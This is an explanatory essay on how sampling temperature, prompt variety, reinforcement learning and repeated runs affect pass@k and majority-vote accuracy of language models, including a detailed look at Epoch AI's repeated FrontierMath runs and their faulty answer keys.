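A higher temperature raises the chances of all the unlikely tokens together, and there are tens of thousands of them. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, describe this with a simple model in which ten good tokens have scores around 0 and 30,000 bad ones have a score of −10. If all ten good tokens score exactly 0, the chance of drawing a bad one is

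30,000 · e^(−10/t) / (10 + 30,000 · e^(−10/t))

| Temperature | Chance that a token is bad | Chance that 500 tokens include no bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0006% | 99.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.02% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 1.0 | 12% | practically 0 |

The exact temperatures depend on the invented scores, but the collapse is sudden regardless. Du and colleagues also assume that each bad token raises the chance of another from p to 1 − (1 − p)², so at temperature 1 a run of bad tokens would raise it from 12% to 23%, 40%, 64% and 87%. A good token lowers it again. Nucleus sampling, which cuts off the least likely tokens, should postpone the collapse.

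Real models behave in a similar way. Du and colleagues measured entropy, or how evenly a model's probability is spread over the possible next tokens. As they raised the temperature, entropy grew slowly and then rose sharply. Some increase was expected, because a higher temperature flattens the probabilities by definition. So they also computed entropy at the higher temperatures while making the model follow the text it had written at temperature 0. Entropy then stayed low, so the spike must come from the text itself going wrong. They call the temperature at which the logarithm of entropy starts to curve upwards the entropy turning point.

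### The best temperature for a given number of attempts

In early experiments with a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

Du and colleagues tested many more models, 13 on each of two tasks, with 256 attempts per problem at each temperature. They took a majority vote on 200 MATH problems and measured pass@k on 100 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. This table shows the average number of points lost with 128 attempts at each fixed temperature, compared with each model's best temperature.

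| Temperature | Majority vote on MATH | Pass@k on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Chosen from the entropy turning point | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Voting did best at temperatures around 0.5 to 0.7 and pass@k around 0.9. The comparison also switches from mathematics to programming, so the scoring rule may not fully explain the difference. All four general-purpose models tested on both MATH and MBPP did best at higher temperatures on MBPP. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, did best between 0.3 and 0.7 on MATH and between 0.7 and 1.1 on MBPP. The last row gives better evidence that the scoring rule matters. To choose a temperature, Du and colleagues use the turning point for voting and add 0.1 for pass@k. They worked out the 0.1 on MATH alone, and it cut the average loss on MBPP from 1.1 points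 to 0.5.

The rule needs no answer key, and about 40 sample texts are enough to find the turning point. The best temperature was about 0.9 to 1.1 for models with extra training on the task and about 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models. A possible explanation is that specialized models give wrong tokens lower scores, so their text stays coherent at higher temperatures.

When the final answer is chosen by vote, the best temperature depends on the number of attempts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, varied the temperature in steps of 0.1 on mathematics problems and kept adding attempts until the vote's accuracy settled. As the temperature rose, single attempts became less accurate but the settled vote became more accurate, often peaking near a temperature of 1.0. With few attempts, the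 best temperature was lower, because answers vary more at high temperatures and it takes many attempts to show which is the most common.

The limit on voting therefore depends on temperature. Li, Zhang and colleagues don't know why the peak is near 1.0, but suggest it may be because models are usually trained at that temperature. Du and colleagues found a lower range, 0.5 to 0.7, for general-purpose models. The results could differ because the studies used different models, because 128 attempts may be too few for the vote to settle at high temperatures, or because Du and colleagues sampled only from the 20 most likely tokens on MATH.

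Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried adjusting the temperature during sampling. They lowered the temperature if the two leading answers were close after the first few attempts, and raised it if one was far ahead. With 40 attempts per problem on MATH, this increased the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B over ten starting temperatures from 36.5% to 38.7%. The score from the best starting temperature only went from 40.8% to 41.0%, so the method mostly helps when the initial choice is bad.

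### Mixing temperatures

If the best temperature differs between problems, spreading the attempts over several temperatures seems natural. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, did this with four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks. They made 1,024 attempts per problem at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one attempt at temperature 0. The share of problems solved by at least one of these attempts was on average 7.3 points higher than pass@1,024 at temperature 0.6.

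Mixing temperatures used about 12,000 attempts, compared with 1,024 at a single temperature. To check whether the extra attempts alone could explain the gain, Wu and colleagues made 13,312 attempts at a single temperature with Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition. After GPT-5 read the reasoning and removed lucky guesses, the attempts beyond 1,024 solved no more problems. Mixing temperatures gained 6.7 points, or two problems.

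Wu and colleagues concluded that some hard problems are solvable only at particular temperatures. Their main example is a problem that the model solved twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. But if the success rate were two in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts at 0.9 would still fail about one time in seven. They add that none of the attempts at 0.9 followed the reasoning that had worked at 0.7, which gives their conclusion some support, but two successes are weak evidence.

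Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the success rate on each problem changes with temperature. They typically made 1,500 attempts per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, with four models and three benchmarks. Almost every problem's success rate had a single peak. At temperature 0, apart from small variation introduced by servers, the success rate is either 1 or 0. If it is 1, it falls as the temperature rises, and if it is 0, it climbs to a peak and then falls. Many easy problems peak just above 0, because a little randomness is enough to move the model off its wrong first choice.

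With these curves, Orly and colleagues could calculate the best way to divide k attempts among temperatures. The chance that all attempts at a problem fail is the product of each attempt's failure rate at its temperature. Averaged over problems, this chance is a convex function of the number of attempts at each temperature if fractional attempts are allowed, so a computer can find the minimum quickly.

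The best mixture beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but tuning the single temperature to k removed most of that advantage. An even spread over all temperatures, as in Wu and colleagues' scheme, did slightly worse than a tuned single temperature but never very badly, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who can't tune. Wu and colleagues compared their mixture with a temperature of 0.6 for every problem and model, rather than with the best temperature for 1,024 attempts, which explains much of the 7.3 points.

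### The two dulling effects

Orly and colleagues explain the small gain from mixing by two "dulling effects".

The short-sampling effect is the loss of useful attempts on each problem when attempts are split between temperatures. Suppose two equally hard problems have different best temperatures. Each has a success rate of P_E at its own best temperature and practically zero at the other's. At a compromise temperature in between, both have a success rate of P_C. If half of the k attempts use each best temperature, only k/2 have a realistic chance of solving a given problem, so the probability that all attempts fail is about e^(−P_E·k/2). If all k attempts use the compromise temperature, that probability is about e^(−P_C·k). Splitting is better only if P_E is more than twice P_C.

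For example, let P_E be 2% and k be 100. Splitting the attempts solves each problem 64% of the time. A compromise temperature with a success rate of 1.2% per attempt solves each problem 70% of the time, even though each attempt is less likely to succeed than one at the right temperature. If the compromise rate were only 0.8%, it would solve each problem 55% of the time, and splitting would be better.

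The Goldilocks effect is that temperature matters mainly for problems whose per-attempt success rate p is near 1/k, which affect pass@k most. Orly and colleagues define a problem's hardness H as −1/ln(1 − p), the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of success. The gain from a further attempt is greatest for problems with H = k. If k is α times H, the gain is α·e^(1−α) times that maximum. This fraction stays above 37% only for α between 0.16 and 3.15, or H between about 32 and 630 at k = 100.

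Because of these two effects, a single temperature does nearly as well as a mixture. Only problems of similar hardness matter at a given k, and these mostly share a range of temperatures that work at least half as well as the best. This shared range narrows as problems get harder, but only logarithmically. In the two-problem example above, two attempts solve 50.5% with one at each temperature, compared with 49.6% with both at the better single temperature. With three attempts, the best mixture leads by 0.2 points. From four attempts on, it is best to run them all at the high temperature.

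The best temperature depends mainly on k, which the evaluator knows, so tuning is easier. To test this, Orly and colleagues randomly distorted the mix of easy and hard problems, chose temperatures on the distorted benchmark and tried them on the original. Even with heavy distortion, about 90% of the chosen temperatures lowered the score by less than 10%.

### Varied prompts and several models

Users can't tune the temperature of models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5, which accept only a temperature of 1. The experiments above used open models, most with 20 billion parameters or fewer. Du and colleagues' result for specialized models suggests that 1 may be a decent setting for heavily trained models, but only the companies that run these restricted models can test other temperatures on them. Users who want more variety have to get it another way, most obviously by varying the prompt.

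In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models write short ideas for solving each problem and added a different idea to the prompt for each attempt. GPT-4o-mini then made 100 attempts.

| Benchmark | Same prompt every time | Ideas from the same model | Ideas from four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.5% | 83.5% | 87.0% |
| MATH | 73.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
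| HumanEval | 90.9% | 93.3% | 95.1% |

These are pass@100 scores. MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so attempts spread over more options are more likely to include the right one by luck, which may explain some of the gain. HumanEval checks whole programs, so luck has little effect there, but the gain is only seven problems out of 164.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tried adding ideas to the prompt that ranged from suggestions for baking recipes to a word-for-word repetition of the question. Neither extreme helped, and ideas directly relevant to the question worked best. On MBPP, varied instructions on how to approach a problem raised pass@100 from 82.1% to 89.9%, while a passage of nonsense verse gave 81.6%. In a sweep of temperatures from 0 to 1.4 on HumanEval, varied prompts helped at each setting, so they seem to add something that a higher temperature alone doesn't.

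Attempts can also be divided among different models. Jeong describes work by Zhang and colleagues on OSCA, a method that divides a budget among combinations of model, temperature and language and can beat any single combination. The arithmetic of the short-sampling effect suggests that mixing models might help more than mixing temperatures, because an intermediate temperature can work fairly well on both problems, but there is no intermediate between two models. Suppose each of two models solves a different half of a benchmark, with a success rate of 2% per attempt, and never solves the other half. With 100 attempts per problem, either model alone solves 43% of the benchmark, while 50 attempts from each solve 64%.

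### Why variety is less reliable for a vote

Variety can lower pass@k if it makes the attempts much worse, but not if it leaves the average success rate on a problem unchanged. The probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k), where p_i is the success rate of attempt i. For a given average success rate, this product is largest when the rates are all equal, so mixing good and bad settings is never worse than using one setting with their average success rate.

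Mixing attempts from two models can make a vote fail, because a vote needs the right answer to be the most common one. Suppose model A gives the right answer 40% of the time and a certain wrong answer 35% of the time, while model B gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time. With enough attempts, a vote among A's answers is right, but a vote among equal numbers from both models is wrong, since the right answer has 30% and the wrong one 40%. Pass@k is close to 100% in both cases. If the two models made different mistakes, mixing them could instead correct a vote that would otherwise be wrong.

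Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the same kinds of varied prompts on MATH. Under majority vote, varying the prompt gave no consistent improvement over repeating one prompt.

### What reinforcement learning does to the curve

Training can also make each attempt more reliable but the attempts less varied. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, at temperature 0.6.

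The trained models did better with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In a run that Yue and colleagues followed from the start, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Training a 7B model increased the number of Minerva problems it solved nearly every time, but also the number it never solved.

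This looks like the effect of a lower temperature. To check, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs had the same entropy as the base model's. Its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's, so lost randomness explains only part of the difference. By contrast, a small model they tested that was trained by distillation, meaning it learned from a stronger model's written solutions, was well ahead of its base model at every k.

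One objection is that a base model's late successes on mathematics are guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, that takes the reasoning into account. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of that work, the trained models stay ahead once the guesses are removed. Yue and colleagues had read some of the reasoning themselves. On the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the much harder AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six. These numbers are small, but they don't suggest that the base model guesses more. Guessing also can't explain the same crossover in the programming results.

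Wu and colleagues' own comparison came out differently. They gave Qwen3-4B and Polaris-4B-Preview, a version with further reinforcement learning, 128 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem. Polaris's lead narrowed as the number of attempts k grew, but Qwen3-4B caught up only when they pooled its attempts at temperatures from 0 to 1.4, which gave it many times more attempts. Each model then failed on three problems. However, Qwen3-4B can already reason at length before answering, whereas most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests used a raw base model for comparison.

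Others accept that pass@k falls but dispute the reason. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Some problems that the model could not solve at first became solvable during training, but this alone is weak evidence, since a problem picked for its failures will sometimes be solved in a second round of attempts without any training. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Training only on problems where all eight practice attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes could lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

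*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training may narrow what a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, argues that the effect depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), concentrating a model's answers through training helps on easy problems, but problems at the edge of its ability require varied answers.

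The most detailed account of the mechanism is in *Don't Let Gains FADE*. Under the standard training rule, the push that a problem gives to its own success rate is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time and 0.01 for one it solves 1% of the time, so the middling problems improve fastest. The paper describes the result on the scale of log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

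log-odds after training = shift + stretch × log-odds before training

plus some noise. A positive shift helps every problem equally. A stretch above 1 pushes problems that start below 50% further down. With a shift of 1, say, and the stretch of 1.23 that the paper measured for the standard rule, problems with a success rate below about 1.3% end up harder than before. Since problems with success rates near 1/k decide pass@k, a model like that could gain at k = 1 and lose ground after a hundred or so attempts, which is roughly where Yue and colleagues found the crossover.

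On SWE-bench Verified, the standard reinforcement learning rule lowered the exponent b from 0.39 to 0.34. This exponent measures how fast the shortfall from 100% shrinks with more attempts, so halving the shortfall takes nearly eight times as many attempts instead of about six. A trained model with a flatter curve loses some of its lead over the base model as the number of attempts k grows, though it doesn't necessarily fall behind. Two rules that give more weight to harder problems ended with exponents of 0.39 and 0.37, so the flattening comes from the choice of rule, not from reinforcement learning itself.

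On LiveCodeBench, the best pass@100 came from rules that gave the most weight to problems with success rates between 0.25 and 0.4. Weighting the hardest problems most heavily worked less well, because a problem with one success in hundreds of attempts gives a very noisy signal. The paper's method, FADE, starts by giving the most weight to harder problems and shifts it to easier ones as the model's average success rate rises during training. It also gives failed attempts more weight if the model's entropy drops too low. On LiveCodeBench, FADE beat the standard rule and the best fixed alternatives at every k.

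## Repeated runs of frontier models on FrontierMath

Most of the experiments so far used open models that are cheap to run hundreds or thousands of times. A frontier model may use up to a million tokens on one hard mathematics problem, so evaluators usually stop after a few dozen runs. The most informative runs of this kind are those that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, did on its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

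### Answers that are hard to guess

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of unpublished problems from more than 60 mathematicians. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Tiers 1 to 3 range from hard undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4, added in 2025, is research-level. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of the problems and solutions.

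The model can reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, and a script compares the answer with the answer key. Answers are exact numbers or mathematical objects, and reviewers check that the chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics is below 1%. By contrast, Yona and colleagues' list of 1,000 common answers included the correct answers to 73% of the problems in MATH.

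A 1% limit on the chance of guessing an answer would not be strict enough by itself, since 32 independent guesses with a 1% chance each would be right at least once 28% of the time. But most FrontierMath answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so the chance of guessing one is usually far smaller. Models do sometimes reach an answer with less mathematics than the author intended. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, noted that models had solved two of his problems with numerical shortcuts. Those solutions were valid, not lucky guesses.

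### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

The main experiment appears in Epoch AI's post *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025). Epoch ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, with a limit of a million tokens per attempt. It had planned to use GPT-5's high reasoning setting, but a software bug set it to medium. OpenAI had also run ChatGPT Agent, which can search the web, 16 times on the same problems, and Epoch graded those runs.

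| Runs (k) | GPT-5: problems solved | GPT-5: pass@k | ChatGPT Agent: problems solved | ChatGPT Agent: pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | 80 | 27% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 99 | 34% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 117 | 40% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 130 | 45% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 142 | 49% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | | |

Successive doublings of k raised GPT-5's pass@k by 5.4, 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5 points, whereas log-linear growth would add the same number of points each time. The gains shrank by about one point per doubling. If that continued, the next doubling would add 0.5 points and later ones nothing, so Epoch estimated that GPT-5's pass@k would level off below 50%.

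To check this, Epoch randomly chose ten problems that no run of any model had solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. None of these runs solved a problem.

Epoch then pooled these runs with its others, for a total of 127, including runs of older models and one of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%). The models mostly solved the same problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other model solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it could search the web for obscure results.

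Epoch estimated a cap of 70% for all these models together. It started from the 57%, added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and added another 6 for the remaining models, assuming that further runs would help them as much as they would help ChatGPT Agent. Epoch allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which left about 20% of the benchmark out of reach for the models of the time.

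### How firm the caps are

A model that fails a problem in all 32 runs may be unable to solve it, or may just have a very low chance of solving it on each attempt. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. One attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so the model needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. That chance is 3% with 32 runs and 12% with 132. Epoch would still count this problem as within reach, which seems right, since a model that got each step right 90% of the time would solve it in 35% of attempts.

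The check on ten problems also doesn't establish a cap below 50%. The ten were drawn from 125 problems that no run had solved. If GPT-5 could solve 30 of the 125 within 100 more attempts, a random ten would still miss all 30 about 6% of the time. Solving those 30 would raise GPT-5's score from 46% to 56%. The check does rule out a large number of problems that need only 100 more attempts, as Epoch concluded.

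The extrapolation rule matters even more. Epoch assumed that the gain falls by a fixed number of points with each doubling, but it could just as well fall by a fixed proportion. This makes little difference for GPT-5, whose remaining gains would add up to about 4 points, with the curve leveling off at 50%. For ChatGPT Agent, whose gains were 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 points, the remaining gains would add up to about 20 points instead of 6, raising the cap from 55% to 69%. Epoch used the ChatGPT Agent figure twice in its total for all models, and using 20 points both times raises that total to about 100%. This is surely too high, because it assumes that the additional problems would all be different, but the data don't establish Epoch's figure of 70%.

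Epoch acknowledged that it could not rule out a curve that grows very slowly and never stops. The bend in GPT-5's curve is well supported, but its final level is much less certain.

### Wrong answer keys

Eight months later, many of the problems turned out to be faulty. OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), a Chinese news report. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems and had mathematicians review each one. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and most of the flags seemed valid. The corrected version came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrected and 7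 removed in Tier 4.

The share of problems with errors in Tiers 1 to 3 was 128 of 300, or 43%, much higher than earlier estimates. A 2024 review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20, and the October 2025 calculation used 10% to be cautious.

How much these errors contributed to the apparent ceiling depends on how often they made problems unsolvable. At the same error rate, about 124 of the 290 private problems were faulty, almost as many as the 125 that no run had solved. At most, if every error had made its problem unsolvable, errors would explain almost all of the unsolved problems. If errors had no effect on which problems the models solved, about 53 of the 125 unsolved problems would be faulty, or 18% of the benchmark.

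The true figure is probably closer to the upper one, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. This had already happened on Tier 4, where Epoch found issues with two problems while grading GPT-5.2 Pro and had to credit five model configurations that had answered correctly. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, and a fatal error always kept models from getting credit, no model could have scored much above 67%. Errors in the answer key may therefore account for most of the gap between the estimated 70% cap and a perfect score. That would leave no room for the 20% of sound problems that Epoch put beyond the models' reach.

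Regrading the 32 runs against the corrected key would replace these bounds with a single number. Later scores can't, because they reflect both better models and the corrected key. In June 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the corrected Tiers 1 to 3 in one run, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Like any unsolvable problems, those with wrong answer keys lower the score by the same factor at every number of attempts, so the curve keeps its shape. If 193 of the 290 problems (two thirds) are sound and include all of GPT-5's successes, its scores become 44%, 52%, 59%, 64%, 67% and 69%. The last doubling of attempts still adds less than a third as much as the first.

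*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, found an even larger effect. Excluding flawed questions and correcting the grading raised pass@4 by an average of 43 points on three sets of problems from public sources. The auditors blamed the benchmark or the grader in 148 of the 152 cases they examined, and the model in the other four. On the physics questions in HLE, another benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's corrected pass@4 was 91%. Its average score per attempt was 79%, up from 47% before the audit.

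### Why this curve bends and the 2024 curves looked straight

Some of Brown and colleagues' curves also bent, as any curve must when it nears 100%. The ones that looked straight ran through the middle of the range, near 37%, where the formula the paper fitted is steepest. GPT-5's curve lies in that region too. A version of the formula that matches GPT-5's scores at 1 and 32 runs gives 33%, 36%, 39% and 43% in between, which is almost a straight line. The measured curve rises faster at first and then slows, so it is two or three percentage points higher in the middle.

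The short range of k doesn't explain the bend, since a short stretch of a smooth curve usually looks straighter than a long one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at a similar level on MATH, 26%. Its fitted curve reaches 74% after 32 attempts, with gains per doubling that shrink only from 11 points to 7. GPT-5 reached 46%, and its gains shrank from 5.4 points to 1.5. The short range does hide the later part of the curve, where problems with success rates below about 3% start to contribute.

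The type of answer matters more at large k. Over thousands of attempts on MATH, lucky guesses keep adding to the success rate, but they almost never occur on FrontierMath. Within the first 32 attempts, guessing adds little on either benchmark, so it can't explain much of the difference there.

The remaining explanation is the spread of difficulty across problems. GPT-5 solved about 85 problems per run and 134 in total, so its average success rate on the problems it ever solved was about 63%. The same calculation for Llama on MATH gives about 36%. GPT-5 solves most problems either more often than not or almost never, so additional runs solve few new ones.

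Faulty answer keys put some problems in the lower group, but they can't explain why so few problems fall between the groups. One possible reason is that a frontier model already makes several tries within a single attempt. With a million tokens and a Python tool, GPT-5 can test an approach on small cases, drop it and start another. A problem it would solve one time in 50 with a short answer may become one it solves most of the time. This is a guess, and Epoch's runs can't test it because they all had the same token budget.

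### Tier 4 and the growing tally

Epoch also counts the Tier 4 problems that any model has ever solved, out of 48 private ones in the original version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* post reported nine in October 2025. GPT-5 Pro had just solved six problems in each of two runs and eight across both, so its pass@2 was 17%, compared with 13% for one run. GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 15 in a single run and raised the count from 13 to 17.

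Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, with GPT-5.4, the number of problems solved by at least one model reached 20, or 42%. Epoch ran GPT-5.4 ten more times at its highest reasoning setting and got a pass@10 of 38%, close to the share that all models together had ever solved. GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more compute, also scored 38%, in one run. It solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

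In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in the corrected Tier 4, according to QbitAI. Pantone, who wrote the problem, said the solution was close to his own. The model's own score was 97.6%. The count of problems solved by any model combines models of very different strength, so it isn't a pass@k curve, and some of its rise comes from the 12 corrections and 7 removals. It does show that a problem out of reach for one model may be within reach of another. As of October 2025, 39 of the 48 problems had never been solved, and within a year models had solved every problem that remained in the corrected version.

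### Eleven attempts at one problem

One of GPT-5.4's ten extra runs solved a problem by Bartosz Naskręcki that no model had solved before. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* covers eleven separate attempts, one of them correct. He doesn't name the model, but the number matches Epoch's original run plus the ten extra ones. With one success in eleven, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 0.2% to 41%. If the true rate were 1 in 11, ten runs would all fail 39% of the time.

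The problem asks for a large integer, and Naskręcki's solution has seven steps. He recorded which attempts found each step fully or in part.

| Step | Attempts that found it fully | Attempts that found it in part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify a simpler underlying structure | 5 | 6 |
| 2. Compute a key invariant | 7 | 4 |
| 3. Recognize that the objects belong to a special class | 1 | 7 |
| 4. Derive explicit associated objects | 2 | 5 |
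| 5. Express the count in terms of those objects | 1 | 5 |
| 6. Work out which cases meet the constraints | 3 | 4 |
| 7. Use a symmetry to simplify the final sum | 1 | 1 |

All eleven attempts began with some algebra and brute-force experiments on small cases. None of the ten failed attempts fully found step 3, 5 or 7. Someone who had seen only those ten might have concluded that the model could not solve the problem.

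The seven steps in the table do not seem to be independent, unlike the ten in Epoch's example. If they were, the success rates in the table imply that about one attempt in 93,000 would get all seven, but one in eleven did. Once a run has found the underlying structure, the later steps are probably much easier, so multiplying the success rates of separate steps can make a problem look far harder than it is. The counts are rough, though. Naskręcki produced the analysis with Claude Code, and his total scores for the ten failed attempts are half a point to a point lower than the sums of his marks for the individual steps.

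The wrong answers show that the correct one is hard to guess. Three attempts extrapolated from small cases and overshot the correct integer by 6.4% to 6.8%. More guesses of that kind would probably have missed by a similar amount. Two other attempts answered zero.

A majority vote would have failed here, since at least two attempts answered 0 and only one gave the right answer. The model's stated confidence would not have helped either, because the correct attempt also called its answer a best guess. Epoch could identify the correct answer only because it had the answer key.

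### Repeated runs of newer models on other tasks

Later benchmarks have run 2026 models repeatedly, though seldom as many times as Epoch's 32. *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a set of research-level mathematics problems, is an exception, as its evaluators ran every model 100 times per problem. They used Chen and colleagues' unbiased formula.

*AutoformBench* (2026), which tests models on advanced mathematics in Lean, includes three runs on a fixed panel of 72 problems. The panel contains only problems that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved, so it is useful for measuring reliability but not for finding a plateau, because it leaves out the problems that would cause one. Successful runs often followed the same route. On one theorem, they all used the same chain of ideas, although their Lean code looked very different.

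The clearest recent curve comes from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), with eight runs per task on financial auditing. The pass@k of Claude Opus 5.5 bends even more sharply than GPT-5's on FrontierMath:

| Runs (k) | At least one success (pass@k) | All k succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 79% | 60% |
| 4 | 84% | 50% |
| 8 | 87% | 44% |

Opus 5.5 passed 44% of the tasks in all eight runs and failed 13% in all eight. If it had the same 69% chance of passing every task, it would pass virtually all of them at least once in eight runs, and only 5% in all eight.

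The last column also shows that models with nearly the same single-run score can differ in how consistently they solve tasks. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 29% and 28% of tasks in one run. Gemini passed 18% of the tasks in all eight runs and Kimi passed almost none, so Gemini's successes are concentrated on tasks it solves reliably, while Kimi's are spread over many more tasks. For two runs, pass@2 equals twice the single-run score minus the share of tasks on which both runs succeed, which gives about 41% for Kimi and 34% for Gemini. Kimi therefore gains about twice as much from the second run as Gemini does, a difference that can't be predicted from their single-run scores alone.

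## More attempts or longer reasoning: comparisons at equal compute

Eight runs use about eight times as much compute as one, no matter how little the later runs add. The results of Epoch's 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 FrontierMath problems are detailed enough to calculate how much compute each additional solved problem took.

### The price of one more solved problem

The first run used 290 attempts and solved 85 problems, or about 3.4 attempts per solved problem. Going from 16 runs to 32 used another 4,640 attempts and solved four more problems, or 1,160 attempts per additional problem.

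| Runs | Attempts | Newly solved problems | Attempts per newly solved problem | The same, skipping problems solved in earlier rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 85 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 290 | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| 3 to 4 | 580 | 13 | 45 | 29 |
| 5 to 8 | 1,160 | 9 | 129 | 78 |
| 9 to 16 | 2,320 | 7 | 331 | 191 |
| 17 to 32 | 4,640 | 4 | 1,160 | 640 |

Each attempt could use up to a million tokens, so by the end, solving one more problem took up to 1.16 billion tokens. Some of those tokens were wasted because many of the problems turned out to have faulty answer keys.

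The nonprofit METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, describes how to summarize such returns with one number, the elasticity, which is the change in the logarithm of the score divided by the change in the logarithm of spending. It stays constant if returns follow a power law. For GPT-5, it was 0.25 over the first doubling of spending and fell with each later doubling, reaching 0.04 over the last, which raised the number of solved problems by 3%.

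Using the same 4,640 attempts to try 4,640 new problems of the same kind once each would have solved about 1,360 of them. Anyone with many problems and a fixed budget therefore has to decide which problem should get the next attempt.

### Moving attempts to other problems

*More Bang for the Buck* proposes a rule called Reset-and-Discard. The system makes one attempt at every problem, drops the ones it solved, and repeats with the rest until the budget runs out.

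The argument for the rule is that a failed attempt makes it more likely that a problem is hard. Suppose half the problems in a pool have a success rate of 50% and the other half 1%. An attempt at an untried problem succeeds 25.5% of the time, compared with 17% for a problem that has been tried once without success and 11% after two failures. The paper proves that an untried problem is the better choice for any mix of difficulties, and that moving on after each attempt is better than moving on after two or more.

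The paper compares Reset-and-Discard with solving to completion, which means staying with each problem until an attempt succeeds. A problem with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average. When the exponent b is below 1, as it usually is for language models, so many problems have tiny success rates that the average of 1/p over the pool is infinite, and the system eventually gets stuck on one of them. The number of solved problems then grows only like the budget raised to the power b, so with b = 0.35, ten times the budget solves 2.2 times as many problems. Under Reset-and-Discard, the number grows in proportion to the budget until the pool starts to run out of solvable problems.

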